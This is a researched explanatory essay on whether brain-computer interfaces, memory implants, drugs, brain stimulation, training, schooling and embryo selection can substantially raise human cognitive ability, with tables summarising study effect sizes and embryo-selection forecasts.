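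Some critics think the approach leaves too much out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He is surely right about the brain as a whole, but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which are the ones Musk wants a faster link for.

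People may also absorb a great deal from their surroundings without noticing. Zheng and Meister reply to this objection with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their brains partly rewired to match. Even if the brains had adapted perfectly, the kittens would have learned only log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits. This answers the objection for simple statistics such as the angles of lines, but it doesn't show how much a child picks up about things like faces or accents, which must be far more than 2 bits.

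Another reason to be careful with the bit rate is that it measures results, not the work behind them. A mathematician who spends a year finding out whether a conjecture is true, and then says "yes", has produced one bit. A low bit rate therefore doesn't show that human thinking is feeble. But a faster way to say "yes" would probably have saved the mathematician little time.

### The channel or the thinking

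Harrell was limited by the channel, because he knew what he wanted to say but had no good way of saying it. For people who can speak and type, most of the evidence suggests that thinking is the slow part. Expert typists, for example, slow down sharply when they copy random letters. Their fingers can move as fast as before, but they can't take in unpredictable letters quickly enough.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, separates three things that people call bandwidth: how much data the hardware can record, how much of that data a decoder can interpret, and how much the person has chosen to express. More electrodes help the third least. A very sensitive implant might pick up a word that the user was reading silently, or a rude reply the user thought of and decided not to send. Only the user can tell these apart from what they mean to say, and they can do so only as fast as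 people make up their minds.

Jiang also suggests why thought and action might run at matching speeds. Mammals' brains vary several thousandfold in volume, yet their main rhythms are very similar, possibly because they all have to keep time with muscles made from much the same proteins. If so, producing intentions much faster than a body could act on them would have given no evolutionary advantage. This is speculative, and we can infer little from it about thoughts unrelated to movement.

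Musk's case is strongest for pictures. A furniture designer may need an hour to draw a chair they have already imagined, and would welcome an implant that could send the picture directly. But people's mental images are often less detailed than they feel. Zheng and Meister suggest asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the table. Guests generally do this badly, even though the scene seemed vivid a moment before. The designer may find that the imagined chair has no particular number of slats until the drawing requires one. Jiang treats the speed of any such hidden stream of thought as an open question, and no experiment has yet settled it.

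Even a perfect output channel would save most people little time. Someone who writes 2,000 words a day to AI agents, at 50 words a minute, would spend 40 minutes typing. An implant that made this instant would free up about 8% of an eight-hour day, and dictation at 160 words a minute would already save more than two-thirds of those 40 minutes without surgery.

Musk himself doubts that all the extra output from a faster link would be worth having. He told Fridman that fitting an idea into a few words may force people to work out what matters most in it, and that with a higher data rate they would probably become "far more verbose". He also pointed out that a large vocabulary raises a person's effective bit rate, since one word can replace ten. Experts' chunks help in the same way if both speakers share them.

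Information passing from the computer to the brain matters more for understanding. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, point out that screens already deliver information from the internet to the brain. They argue that the eye takes in words very well, and that to improve on it, an implant would have to connect new knowledge with what the person already thinks and believes, which is much harder. They add that keyboards and mice are hard to beat for output.

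The optic nerve can carry about 100 million bits a second, but a reader can take in at most about 45 bits a second, or 450 words a minute, before comprehension suffers. Fable 5.2 writes ten times as fast, so one copy can produce more text than a person could read even without stopping to think. A faster connection into the brain would deliver the text sooner, but the reader would still need just as long to understand it.

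## Could an implant add memory or new abilities to the brain?

A faster link to a computer would leave the brain's own capacity unchanged, but more ambitious proposals would increase it. A student with the right implant might hold ten ideas in mind instead of four, remember far more of what she read, or wake up knowing the contents of a topology textbook.

No implant has given a healthy person more memory or a new ability. The closest experiments produce simple sensations in the brain, help patients remember pictures and words, or test which new patterns of activity a brain can learn to produce.

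### Writing sensations and writing knowledge

In 2021 a team at the University of Pittsburgh let a paralysed man control a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. They also put electrodes in the part of his brain that handles touch. When the robotic hand grasped something, its sensors triggered those electrodes and he felt the contact. This made him much better at using the arm, according to Nautilus' *We've Got News for You About Supercharging Your Brain* (2022).

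The same article describes a chip designed by Ken Shepard, an engineer at Columbia University, to send a camera's picture to a blind person's visual cortex. The chip has 65,000 electrodes on a half-inch square, many more than an earlier implant that produced poor images. In 2022 it still had to pass human trials. If each electrode produced a separate dot of light, which is optimistic, the wearer would see a picture of about 255 by 255 dots, the size of a large icon on a computer screen.

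Such a chip could give its wearer a new ability in a limited sense. With an infrared camera attached, it might let someone see in the dark, though night-vision goggles already do that. If the chip displayed a page of topology, the wearer would still have to read it.

Engineers know roughly where to stimulate the brain to produce a sensation because neighbouring points in a scene activate neighbouring points in the visual cortex, and the brain has a similar map of the skin. Nobody has found a map like this for facts. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. A person's knowledge of horses is stored in the strengths of a great many of them, and many of those connections also store other knowledge.

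Computers can copy files to each other because they use the same format, but brains don't store facts in a shared format. Two people who know that horses eat hay learned it at different times and from different examples, and their neural connections don't match one for one. An implant that loaded the fact would have to work out which connections to change in each user, then change them without disrupting whatever else they do. Present electrodes can't set the strength of a connection. They make neurons fire, which may or may not change the connections.

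Some animal experiments suggest that brains are more alike than this implies. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, experimenters took activity patterns from trained rats and used them to stimulate the same region in other rats. The recipients then remembered better over delays they had never faced. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* reports that the motor cortex produces similar overall patterns in different monkeys making similar movements, and likewise in different mice. The patterns were similar enough for the researchers to decode planned movements across individuals.

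But these animals were doing the same simple things with similar bodies. Two mathematicians have no comparable reason to store a theorem in the same way. Patterns that people share might give an implant a starting point for movements and simple memories, but they would probably help little with a subject like topology.

### Memory prostheses

In the hippocampus, a brain region that helps form lasting memories, signals travel from an area called CA3 to another called CA1. Theodore Berger and colleagues damaged this connection in a rat and replaced it with a chip that recorded from CA3, predicted how CA1 would normally respond and stimulated CA1 to match. According to *Memory Prosthesis*, the rat with the chip succeeded more than 90% of the time on a memory task, while a rat with the same damage and no chip succeeded less than 50% of the time. The chip restored a function the rat had lost,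 and the experimenters could design it because they knew what the healthy connection did.

In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), Hampson, Song and colleagues used a similar model in people. The eight participants had epilepsy, and surgeons had already placed electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures began. Each patient saw a simple image, such as a block of colour, waited while the screen went blank, and then tried to pick it out from four or five images.

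The team recorded from the hippocampus during the task and used the correct trials to model each patient's CA1 activity when memory worked well. They then stimulated CA1 with the patterns the model predicted, and performance rose by 37%. In a second test, patients had to recognize photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and performance rose by 35%, according to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018).

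Hampson and colleagues describe the 37% as a gain in short-term or working memory, but it doesn't mean that patients could hold 37% more in mind, because they had only one image to remember at a time. The stimulation made them more likely to remember that image, which is different from making room for a fifth chunk. The image itself came in through the patient's eyes, not from the stimulation, and the model didn't use what the image showed.

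In a follow-up study of 14 epilepsy patients, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tried to write something more specific into the brain. They derived five fixed stimulation patterns from each patient's own recordings, one each for animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. They then showed the patients new pictures, some with the matching pattern (such as the animal pattern with a picture of a penguin), some with a pattern from the wrong category, and some with no stimulation. Later the patients rated how familiar each picture looked.

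The team had enough data to compare 67 combinations of patient and category.

| Stimulation, compared with none | Memory better | Memory worse | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching category | 9 | 5 | 53 |
| Wrong category | 7 | 9 | 51 |

If the patterns had conveyed "animal" or "tool", the matching ones should have helped much more than the wrong ones. They helped only slightly more, and Roeder and colleagues accept that the patterns were less specific than they had intended. Each patient also saw only six or seven pictures per category with matching stimulation, so the experiment had only about a 10% chance of detecting a real effect in any one combination. Even complete success would have been a modest start on loading knowledge, since a choice among five categories carries only 2.3 bits of information.

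Another method tries to prevent memory lapses, whatever the content being memorized. In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018) used software trained to recognize, from brain activity, when a patient was about to forget an item. Only at those moments, the software triggered stimulation of the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain. *Neuroprosthetics*, a review of the field, notes that this improved memory more consistently than stimulation delivered regardless of the brain's state.

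In a follow-up, *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, 47 patients studied lists of words while similar software monitored them for lapses. Stimulation improved their memory when the electrodes were near white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. A system like this can reduce a person's memory lapses, but it isn't designed to improve their memory when it is already working well.

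Everyone in these human experiments was a patient, because surgeons don't put electrodes into healthy brains for research. That makes it hard to tell enhancement from repair. Among Roeder and colleagues' patients who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, five of the six with impaired memory improved in at least one category, but none of the four with intact memory did. This is what we would expect if stimulation helps only when memory is impaired, though four people are too few to settle the question.

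The trials may also underestimate what a purpose-built implant could do, because doctors placed the electrodes where they would help locate seizures and removed them once they had done so. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a 2026 review, describes current memory implants as "still largely exploratory".

### Which new patterns can a brain learn?

A brain would probably have to produce unfamiliar patterns of activity to use an implant that offered something really new. Experiments with monkeys show that some unfamiliar patterns are much easier to learn than others.

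Suppose two neurons, A and B, receive the same input and so speed up and slow down together. When A fires 10 times a second, so does B, and when A fires 30 times, B does too. On a graph with A's rate along the bottom and B's up the side, every observation falls on one diagonal line. The rest of the graph stays empty, although nothing about either neuron alone rules out those other combinations of rates. Neuroscientists call the region that the activity occupies the intrinsic manifold, which here is the line.

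Suppose the two neurons control a cursor, which rises when both fire fast and falls when both fire slowly. If an experimenter reverses the rule, the monkey only has to swap its old patterns. But if the cursor rises only when A fires fast and B fires slowly, the monkey has to produce a firing pattern off the line, which it has never done.

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, did this with two monkeys and 85 to 91 recording sites in the motor cortex. A graph of the activity would need about 90 axes, one for each site, but ten dimensions captured its main patterns. This ten-dimensional space corresponds to the diagonal line. Each day the monkeys first moved a cursor to targets under a rule that suited their usual patterns. The experimenters then changed the rule without warning and gave the monkeys several hundred attempts at the new one.

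In 42 sessions, patterns inside the manifold could satisfy the new rule, and the monkeys regained good control. In 54 sessions, the new rule required patterns outside the manifold, and control stayed poor. The experimenters chose both kinds of rule to be equally disruptive at first and to require similar changes from individual neurons, so bigger changes alone don't explain the failures.

The monkeys' performance when the original rule returned also suggests that they had learned very little in the harder sessions. They briefly did worse after a rule that fitted the manifold, like someone going back to an old keyboard after getting used to a new one, but showed no such drop after a rule that didn't fit.

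Those sessions lasted only hours. The University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes* describes a longer experiment, published by Emily Oby and colleagues in 2019. After a week of practice and some coaching, a monkey could control the cursor under a rule that its original patterns couldn't satisfy. New patterns had appeared in its motor cortex, and these moved the cursor. So the manifold limits what a brain can learn in a few hours, but practice can overcome at least part of that limit.

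The order in which patterns follow one another seems harder to change. The same laboratories challenged monkeys to run a natural sequence of activity backwards, or to leave its usual path. The monkeys could see on a screen what they had to do and would have earned a reward for it, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) reports that they found it nearly impossible even after extended practice. Orsborn concludes in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (2025) that these sequences "cannot change rapidly". They might change slowly, as the patterns did in 2019, but nobody has shown this.

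These experiments tested how monkeys control movement, so the results may not apply to abstract thought in people. Sadtler and colleagues speculate that recombining familiar ideas may use patterns inside the manifold, while forming a new concept may require patterns outside it. If they are right, the student would still have to go through the slow part of learning topology even with an implant, because her own cortex would have to develop the new patterns. Steve Faloon's 230 hours of practice with digits suggest that this would be similarly slow.

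### A module that works as part of the mind

Another proposal is to leave the brain much as it is and connect it to a machine that does some of the thinking. In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto for brain-computer interfaces, Pugnet (2026) argues that people's ability to direct and understand AI isn't growing as AI improves. Pugnet expects attempts to control AI from outside to work for a few years at most, and thinks the only lasting approach is to join human minds to machines. Interfaces would widen the connection between the two and, Pugnet argues, ultimately expand the mind itself.

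Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, is working on hardware that might make this possible. It aims to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and transmit signals by ultrasound, without putting an implant into brain tissue. If that worked, healthy people might be willing to use it, and experiments would no longer depend on patients who needed surgery anyway.

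Proponents can reasonably argue that today's results are weak evidence about what better hardware could do. Roeder and colleagues could stimulate at most 16 channels in each patient, while roughly 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain. Brains can also adapt to devices they did not evolve to use, as Oby's monkey did in a week. Engineers may not need to understand the brain's code to use it. Speech decoders learned to turn brain activity into words without anyone first working out how neurons represent a phoneme, so perhaps software could learn to write ideas into the brain in the same way.

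Learning to write ideas into the brain would be much harder than learning to decode speech from it, though, because feedback is slower. A speech decoder trains on thousands of sentences, and the software can compare its output for each one with what the user was trying to say. To learn to write an idea, software would have to try a pattern of stimulation, test whether the user now understood the idea, and adjust. A user can attempt a sentence in a few seconds, but testing whether someone has understood a concept in topology takes perhaps half an hour of questions.

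Suppose engineers solved this and built a module that could hold eight interdependent parts of a proof at once. If the module sent the brain only the verdict "true", its user would understand the proof no better than someone who read the verdict on a phone. Sending all eight parts would exceed the user's working memory, which holds about four chunks. To help the user understand the proof, the module would have to continually pick up half-formed thoughts and return partial results, much as areas of the cortex do with one another.

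Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, gives a formal argument that the brain would remain the bottleneck for at least one purpose, consenting to a decision. Call the brain's processing capacity Φ and its traffic with the machine F. The brain has to process all that traffic, so F can't exceed Φ. If the amount a person can properly consent to is g(Φ, F), which rises with both, then:

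g(Φ, F) ≤ g(Φ, Φ)

The right-hand side depends only on the brain, so a more powerful machine can't raise it. For example, an implant might compare ten thousand treatments for its user's illness, but the user could give real consent based only on what their own brain had taken in.

The conclusion depends on Kitamura's assumption that only processing in the user's brain counts towards consent. Kitamura exempts brain organoids (brain tissue grown from stem cells) and treats them as enlarging the brain, though with a growing risk to the user's sense of identity. But an organoid with only a few connections to the cortex would face the same bottleneck as a chip, so an implant should surely be judged by how closely it works with the existing brain, whatever it is made of.

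We might say that the user understands the proof if she can explain it and answer what-if questions with the module's help. She would lose this ability when the battery ran out, but that needn't mean she never understood the proof. A mathematician would also lose her understanding if she lost the right piece of cortex, and we don't conclude that she never had it.

A better test is whether she can use the result without being prompted. A topologist reading about tangled DNA may suddenly realize that a theorem about knots applies to it. Someone whose module only answers questions would have to suspect the connection before asking about it. For the module to work as part of her mind, its contents would have to occur to her as memories do. No experiment has yet put even one fact into a person's mind this way.

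## How much do drugs, stimulation and training improve thinking?

Few healthy people would have brain surgery to do better on a memory test, but many will take a pill, wear electrodes on the scalp or practise a computer game. Researchers have therefore run well over a hundred trials of these non-surgical methods.

The trials use different tests, so their results are usually compared in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average. About two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. On an IQ scale, one standard deviation is 15 points, so a gain of 0.2 standard deviations is equivalent to 3 IQ points and would move an average person past about 8 in every 100 others. The conversion gives only a sense of size, because someone who recalls more words after taking a pill hasn't necessarily become more intelligent. The unit also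 compares people with each other, so it can't measure how far any of them are from a machine.

### Drugs

People who take drugs to think better mostly use three prescription stimulants. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, modafinil for narcolepsy (a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day), and dextroamphetamine for either. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies of healthy adults who were not short of sleep. The table shows how much better people did on two of the drugs than on a placebo, in standard deviations. A dagger marks results that would be unlikely if the drug did nothing.

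| Ability tested | Modafinil | Methylphenidate |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.09 | 0.43† |
| Sustained attention | −0.13 | 0.42† |
| Holding back a wrong response | 0.27 | 0.27† |
| Updating working memory | 0.28† | 0.06 |
| Spatial working memory | 0.21 | −0.14 |
| Switching between tasks | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| All tests together | 0.12† | 0.21† |

Methylphenidate mainly helps people remember things and keep their attention on a dull task. The evidence that it improves working memory is weak. Modafinil improved updating, which means replacing what is in working memory as new information arrives, but that result comes from five studies, and leaving one out can change it. Dextroamphetamine's average effect was 0.21, but the results varied so much that the true effect could be zero. Roberts and colleagues had to leave out 22 papers that didn't report enough data. Many had found no benefit, so the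 true averages may be lower.

Most of these tests are short and require no plan. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues tried all three drugs on a harder task, the knapsack problem, in *Not so smart?* (2023). The player is given items, each with a weight and a value, and has to pack the most valuable load a bag can carry. Suppose the bag holds 10 kilos, and the items are a 6-kilo telescope worth £66 and two 5-kilo lamps worth £50 each. The telescope is worth the most per kilo, but anyone who packs it first has no room for a lamp. The best load is the two lamps, worth £100. Twelve items can make 4,096 combinations, so a player needs a method.

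Forty adults aged 18 to 35 came in four times, at least a week apart, and took a different capsule each time, either one of the drugs or a placebo. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which capsule it was. Ninety minutes later they tried eight problems, each with 10 or 12 items, twice each. The screen showed running totals of weight and value, so they didn't have to add these up themselves.

Participants found the best load about half the time, and the drugs made no clear difference to how often they did. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt, and the easiest problems took them almost as long as the hardest ones did on the placebo. They also moved items in or out of the bag about six more times. But on all three drugs, each move added less value, and the final loads were worth slightly less on average. The first full bag they packed also had less in common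 with the best one, which suggests they were searching less systematically.

The drugs seemed to reverse the players' ranking. People who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, while weaker players tended to rise above it. Puzzlingly, people who did relatively well on methylphenidate or dextroamphetamine tended to do relatively badly on the other, although the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways. The study had only 40 participants, so the reversal needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

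If it is real, a plausible explanation is that thinking works best at moderate levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, chemicals that carry signals between neurons. Roberts and colleagues mention this theory. The drugs raise the levels of both chemicals, so a dose would help someone with too little but push someone already at the best level past it.

### Stimulation through the scalp

Electrical stimulation comes in two main forms. One passes a weak, steady current through the scalp to make neurons more excitable. The other uses a current that changes direction several times a second or more, in the hope that the brain's rhythms will synchronize with it.

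*Long-lasting, dissociable improvements in working memory and long-term memory in older adults* (Grover, Wen and colleagues, 2022) tested the alternating form of stimulation on 60 people aged 65 or over. On four consecutive days, participants had 20 minutes of stimulation while they listened to lists of 20 words and tried to recall them. One group received 60 cycles a second near the front of the brain, another received 4 cycles a second further back, and a third received a sham version. A month later, the first group remembered more words from the start of a list than the sham group did, and the second group remembered more from the end. Both differences were about 0.7 standard deviations, much larger than any of the drug effects.

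Grover and colleagues treat recall of the last words on a list as a measure of working memory. They suggest that the stimulation improved this recall by keeping successive words from interfering with one another. They don't think it increased working memory capacity, because people with greater capacity should also have remembered more words from the middle of the list.

When the researchers swapped the two frequencies in a second experiment with 60 more people, the benefit disappeared, so the feel of the current or the participants' expectation that it would help probably didn't explain the first result. A third experiment reproduced the pattern in 30 people, but it compared only the two treatments and had no sham group.

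Other laboratories have had mixed results with related methods. *Boosting working memory in the elderly* reports gains that grew over ten sessions. In *Long-term effects of bifrontal transcranial alternating current stimulation on verbal working memory*, Raviv, Mashal and Meiron (2025) gave some of their 30 healthy participants a course of stimulation and the rest a sham version. The stimulated group's working memory showed no improvement over the sham group's immediately after the course, but it did four weeks later. *No effects of the theta-frequency transcranial electrical stimulation for recall, attention control* found no reliable benefit on three standard working-memory tasks in young adults, and Chitic, Zdravkov and colleagues, in *Theta Transcranial Alternating Current Stimulation Over the Dorsomedial Prefrontal Cortex*, found none for recognizing pictures. These experiments differed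 from Grover's in the site, the rhythm or the age group, so they don't directly test that result.

*Primary outcomes from the Augmenting Cognitive Training in Older Adults study (ACT)* (2023) reports a much larger trial of steady current, in which 379 older adults did 12 weeks of mental exercises with either real or sham stimulation. Both groups scored higher afterwards and a year later, but the stimulation made no difference. Everyone did the exercises, so we can't tell from this trial whether the exercises or familiarity with the tests raised the scores.

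Stimulation may be more useful for preventing decline. HealthDay's *Cognitive Decline Slowed With Cognitive Remediation in At-Risk Adults* describes a trial of training plus stimulation in 375 older people with past depression or mild cognitive impairment. After two months, the treatment had made almost no difference (0.06 standard deviations). After five years, the treated group was 0.21 standard deviations ahead because it had declined more slowly. Slower decline would matter a great deal to the patients, but the result doesn't suggest that the treatment could raise a healthy person above their previous best.

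*MAXIMIZING COGNITIVE TRAINING OUTCOMES WITH SIMULTANEOUS BRAIN STIMULATION* (Jaeggi, 2024) gives the most favourable account, summarizing four studies with 257 adults. Stimulation helped them learn faster and improved their long-term memory, but its effects on working memory were mixed and typically favoured people who started with lower scores. Grover's participants also gained more if they had scored lower on a general test beforehand.

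### Training and schooling

In a popular working-memory exercise called the n-back, letters appear one at a time, and the player says whether each matches the letter n places earlier. If n is 2, the third letter in K, P, K is a match. People get better at this with practice, but they usually want far transfer, or improvement on tasks unlike the one they practised.

*Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, people gained about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks very similar to those they had practised and 0.3 on other working-memory tasks, but less than 0.1 on far-transfer tests such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. The studies with the biggest gains in working memory did not find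 the most far transfer, though they should have if a better working memory were improving everything else.

Adults who trained their working memory gained 0.10 standard deviations on tests of nonverbal ability, the equivalent of 1.5 IQ points. Even this gain may be overstated. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* found that in four of the five comparisons with the largest effects, the untrained group's scores had dropped for no obvious reason, which made the training look more effective than it was.

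Defenders of training could fairly reply that these programmes often last only 10 or 12 hours. Steve Faloon practised memorising digits for 230 hours and got no better at memorising letters, but that was training in one narrow skill. School is much longer and broader, at roughly a thousand hours a year.

The effect of school is hard to measure because people with higher test scores tend to stay in education longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled data on more than 600,000 people from studies that use three methods to try to get around this problem.

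| Method | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|
| Adjust for people's scores on an earlier test | 1.2 |
| Use changes in the law that kept some pupils at school longer | 2.1 |
| Compare children either side of the birthday cut-off for starting school | 5.2 |

The figure of 5.2 is a poor guide to lasting gains because it comes from children aged about ten, nearly half the tests covered material that schools teach directly, and no study followed the children into adulthood. Changes in schooling laws give better evidence. Norway added two years of compulsory schooling in the 1960s, but some districts made the change before others, so researchers could compare the army intelligence test scores of young men from early and late districts. Across studies of this kind, people tested at around 70 had gained about as much as people tested at 18.

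Ritchie and Tucker-Drob conclude that education is the most consistent and durable method yet found for raising intelligence. They don't know whether the gains from successive years add up, so ten extra years may not add 20 IQ points. They also don't know whether education raises general ability or separate skills. Separate skills might be enough for understanding, since someone who has learned algebra can break up problems that would otherwise overload working memory.

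### Why easy gains may be scarce

Improving one mental function can impair another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment in which stimulating one area of the brain helped people learn numerical material but made their use of it less automatic. Stimulating a different area had the opposite effect. Chunks save effort only when people can use them automatically, so faster learning would not be worth that impairment.

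In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued that trade-offs like this help to explain why people aren't already cleverer. For example, someone who concentrates too little doesn't finish the job, but someone who concentrates too hard may not notice a danger nearby. A drug that sharpens focus can therefore help one person and harm another, or help someone in an exam but harm the same person when they need to be aware of their surroundings.

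Not every gain has to come with an equal loss. Schooling seems to improve several broad kinds of ability at once, and Grover's participants got better at recalling one part of the list without getting worse at another. But Grover's experiment tested only memory for words, so it couldn't have detected losses in other abilities.

In 2009 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg suggested judging which improvements are likely to have hidden drawbacks by asking why evolution hasn't already made them if they are so beneficial. Conditions may have changed since our ancestors' time, evolution may have had no way to produce the change, or the change may promote something we value without increasing the number of descendants we leave. If none of these explanations applies, the change is probably less beneficial than it looks.

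Suppose a drug improved thinking by making the brain use 10% more energy. The brain burns about 400 calories a day, so the user would need about 40 more, roughly the amount in half a biscuit. Our ancestors often went hungry, and needing those extra calories over a bad winter might have killed them. Most people who could buy the drug today have plenty to eat. Evolution's failure to make this change is therefore no evidence against such a drug, though this doesn't show that one is possible.

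Methylphenidate, by contrast, blocks a protein that clears dopamine away, and a mutation that weakened the protein should have a similar effect. The mutation would need little extra food, and better judgement would have helped hunters as much as it helps accountants. If more dopamine improved thinking in general, we would expect people to have it already. So the test gives us reason to suspect a hidden drawback, and Bowman's players, who tried harder and searched less well, may have experienced it. A narrower benefit could still pass the test. A student revising for an exam may be glad to give up some flexibility for better concentration, which could have been dangerous for a hunter.

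The test is inconclusive for working memory, because nobody knows why it holds only about four chunks of information. If a fifth chunk would mainly require more energy, people now have enough food to supply it, but if it would interfere with the other four, it would help people no more today than it would have helped their ancestors.

### Adding the gains together

The separate effects can't simply be added up, because no one person would get all the gains on the same test. Methylphenidate gives 0.21 standard deviations, stimulation about 0.4, working-memory training 0.10 and another year of school 0.14, which would total 0.85, or nearly 13 IQ points. The stimulation figure is an estimate for memory in older adults, and *Left Prefrontal tDCS during Learning Does Not Enhance Subsequent Verbal Episodic Memory*, which cites it, found no benefit in two experiments with young adults. The schooling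 figure comes largely from IQ tests, and the gain lasts for decades, while the methylphenidate figure comes from a mixture of short tests, and the gain lasts for hours.

The gains would probably also overlap. If two treatments both work best for people who start with low scores, the second will help less once the first has raised those scores. Two drugs that both raise dopamine might push it past the best level. The ACT trial tested one combination, and adding stimulation to training produced no further gain.

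For a healthy young adult, the largest credible combined gain seems to be about a third of a standard deviation, or five IQ points. About three points would come from methylphenidate and wear off the same day, and about two would come from an extra year of education. Even this estimate assumes that the two gains add up. A gain of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. A leading mathematician might not benefit from methylphenidate, or might do worse on it if Bowman's reversal holds up.

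## Could embryo selection, gene editing or brain emulation produce far more capable people?

Drugs, stimulation and training all work on a brain that has already developed. Genetic methods would change how the brain develops, and emulation would run a copy of a brain on a computer. Supporters hope for much larger gains from these methods, but so far people can buy only embryo selection, the most modest of them.

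### How embryo selection works

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory and usually transfers one embryo to the womb. Parents who hope for a cleverer child can pay a company to predict each embryo's IQ from its DNA. No common genetic variant has much effect on IQ by itself, so the company uses a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many variants.

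To build a score, researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how much each genetic variant tends to raise or lower the result. Software then counts the copies of each variant in an embryo and adds up their estimated effects. For example, if each copy of one variant adds 0.2 IQ points and each copy of another subtracts 0.1, two copies of the first and one of the second would contribute 0.3 points.

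The accuracy of a score is R², the share of the variation in IQ that it predicts, which runs from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. If parents choose the highest-scoring of n embryos instead of picking one at random, the average gain is roughly:

expected gain = E(n) × 15 × √R² × √½

E(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The 15 converts this into IQ points, √R² allows for the score's inaccuracy, and √½ is there because siblings' scores have half the variance of the whole population's.

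With ten embryos and an R² of 0.10, the gain would be 1.54 × 15 × 0.316 × 0.707, or about 5 IQ points. Five embryos would give about 4 points, and a hundred would give only about 8, because each extra embryo is less likely than the last to beat the best one so far.

Most couples would gain less than this. A typical round of IVF produces about five viable embryos, according to *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019). At age 40, about 60% of a woman's embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes, so even ten embryos might leave only four to choose from. Choosing from four instead of ten reduces the gain from 5 points to about 3.5.

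A score may also be less accurate within a family than it looks. Some variants are more common in well-off families, whose children tend to do better on tests for other reasons, so a score can overstate the effects of those variants. Siblings grow up in the same family, so this part of the score doesn't help parents choose between them. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that companies therefore need to test their scores on pairs of siblings. If half of the R² in the example disappeared in such a test, the gain would fall to about 2.4 points. If the parents also gave equal weight to an unrelated trait, such as a low risk of heart disease, the gain would fall to about 1.7 points, which is less than the gain from an extra year of school.

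These are averages, and the result for any one child is very uncertain. To simulate embryo selection, Karavani and colleagues picked the child with the highest polygenic score for height in each of 28 large families with adult children. That child was the tallest in only 7 families, and was shorter than the family average in 5. Scores for IQ are much less accurate than scores for height.

### Forecasts and company claims

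Published forecasts differ mainly because they assume different values of R². In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) projected a gain of about 11.5 points from the best of ten embryos, assuming a future score that captured all the heritable variation in IQ, which they took to be about half of the total. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Branwen (2016) estimated a gain of at most 9 points from scores that use only common variants, and about 3 from the scores available then. Karavani and colleagues also found a gain of about 3 points for ten embryos, and 2.5 for five, using a score with an R² of 0.043.

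Companies now claim better scores. Kirkegaard's enthusiastic *A new polygenic score for intelligence* reports the company Herasight's claim that its score predicts 16% of the variation in cognitive ability among volunteers in UK Biobank, a large health study. If the score were equally accurate within families, the formula would give a gain of 6.5 points from choosing among ten embryos. A critical analysis, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, calculates that selecting with even an ideal score of this type would gain only about 6 points.

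Another company, Nucleus Genomics, projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. This is probably the gap between the highest and lowest embryos, because a 14.3-point gain over an average embryo would require a score that predicts about 77% of the variation in IQ, close to the highest estimates of IQ's heritability. The gain over an average embryo would then be about 7 points, if the company's score is as good as it says. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the American advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy for IQ and other traits. Nucleus said it would appeal.

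| Estimate for the best of ten embryos | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, ideal future score | 11.5 |
| Branwen, ceiling for common variants | 9 |
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 score | 3 |
| *Science fictions*, ceiling | 6 |
| Herasight (company claim, converted with the formula) | 6.5 |
| Nucleus (company claim, halved) | 7 |

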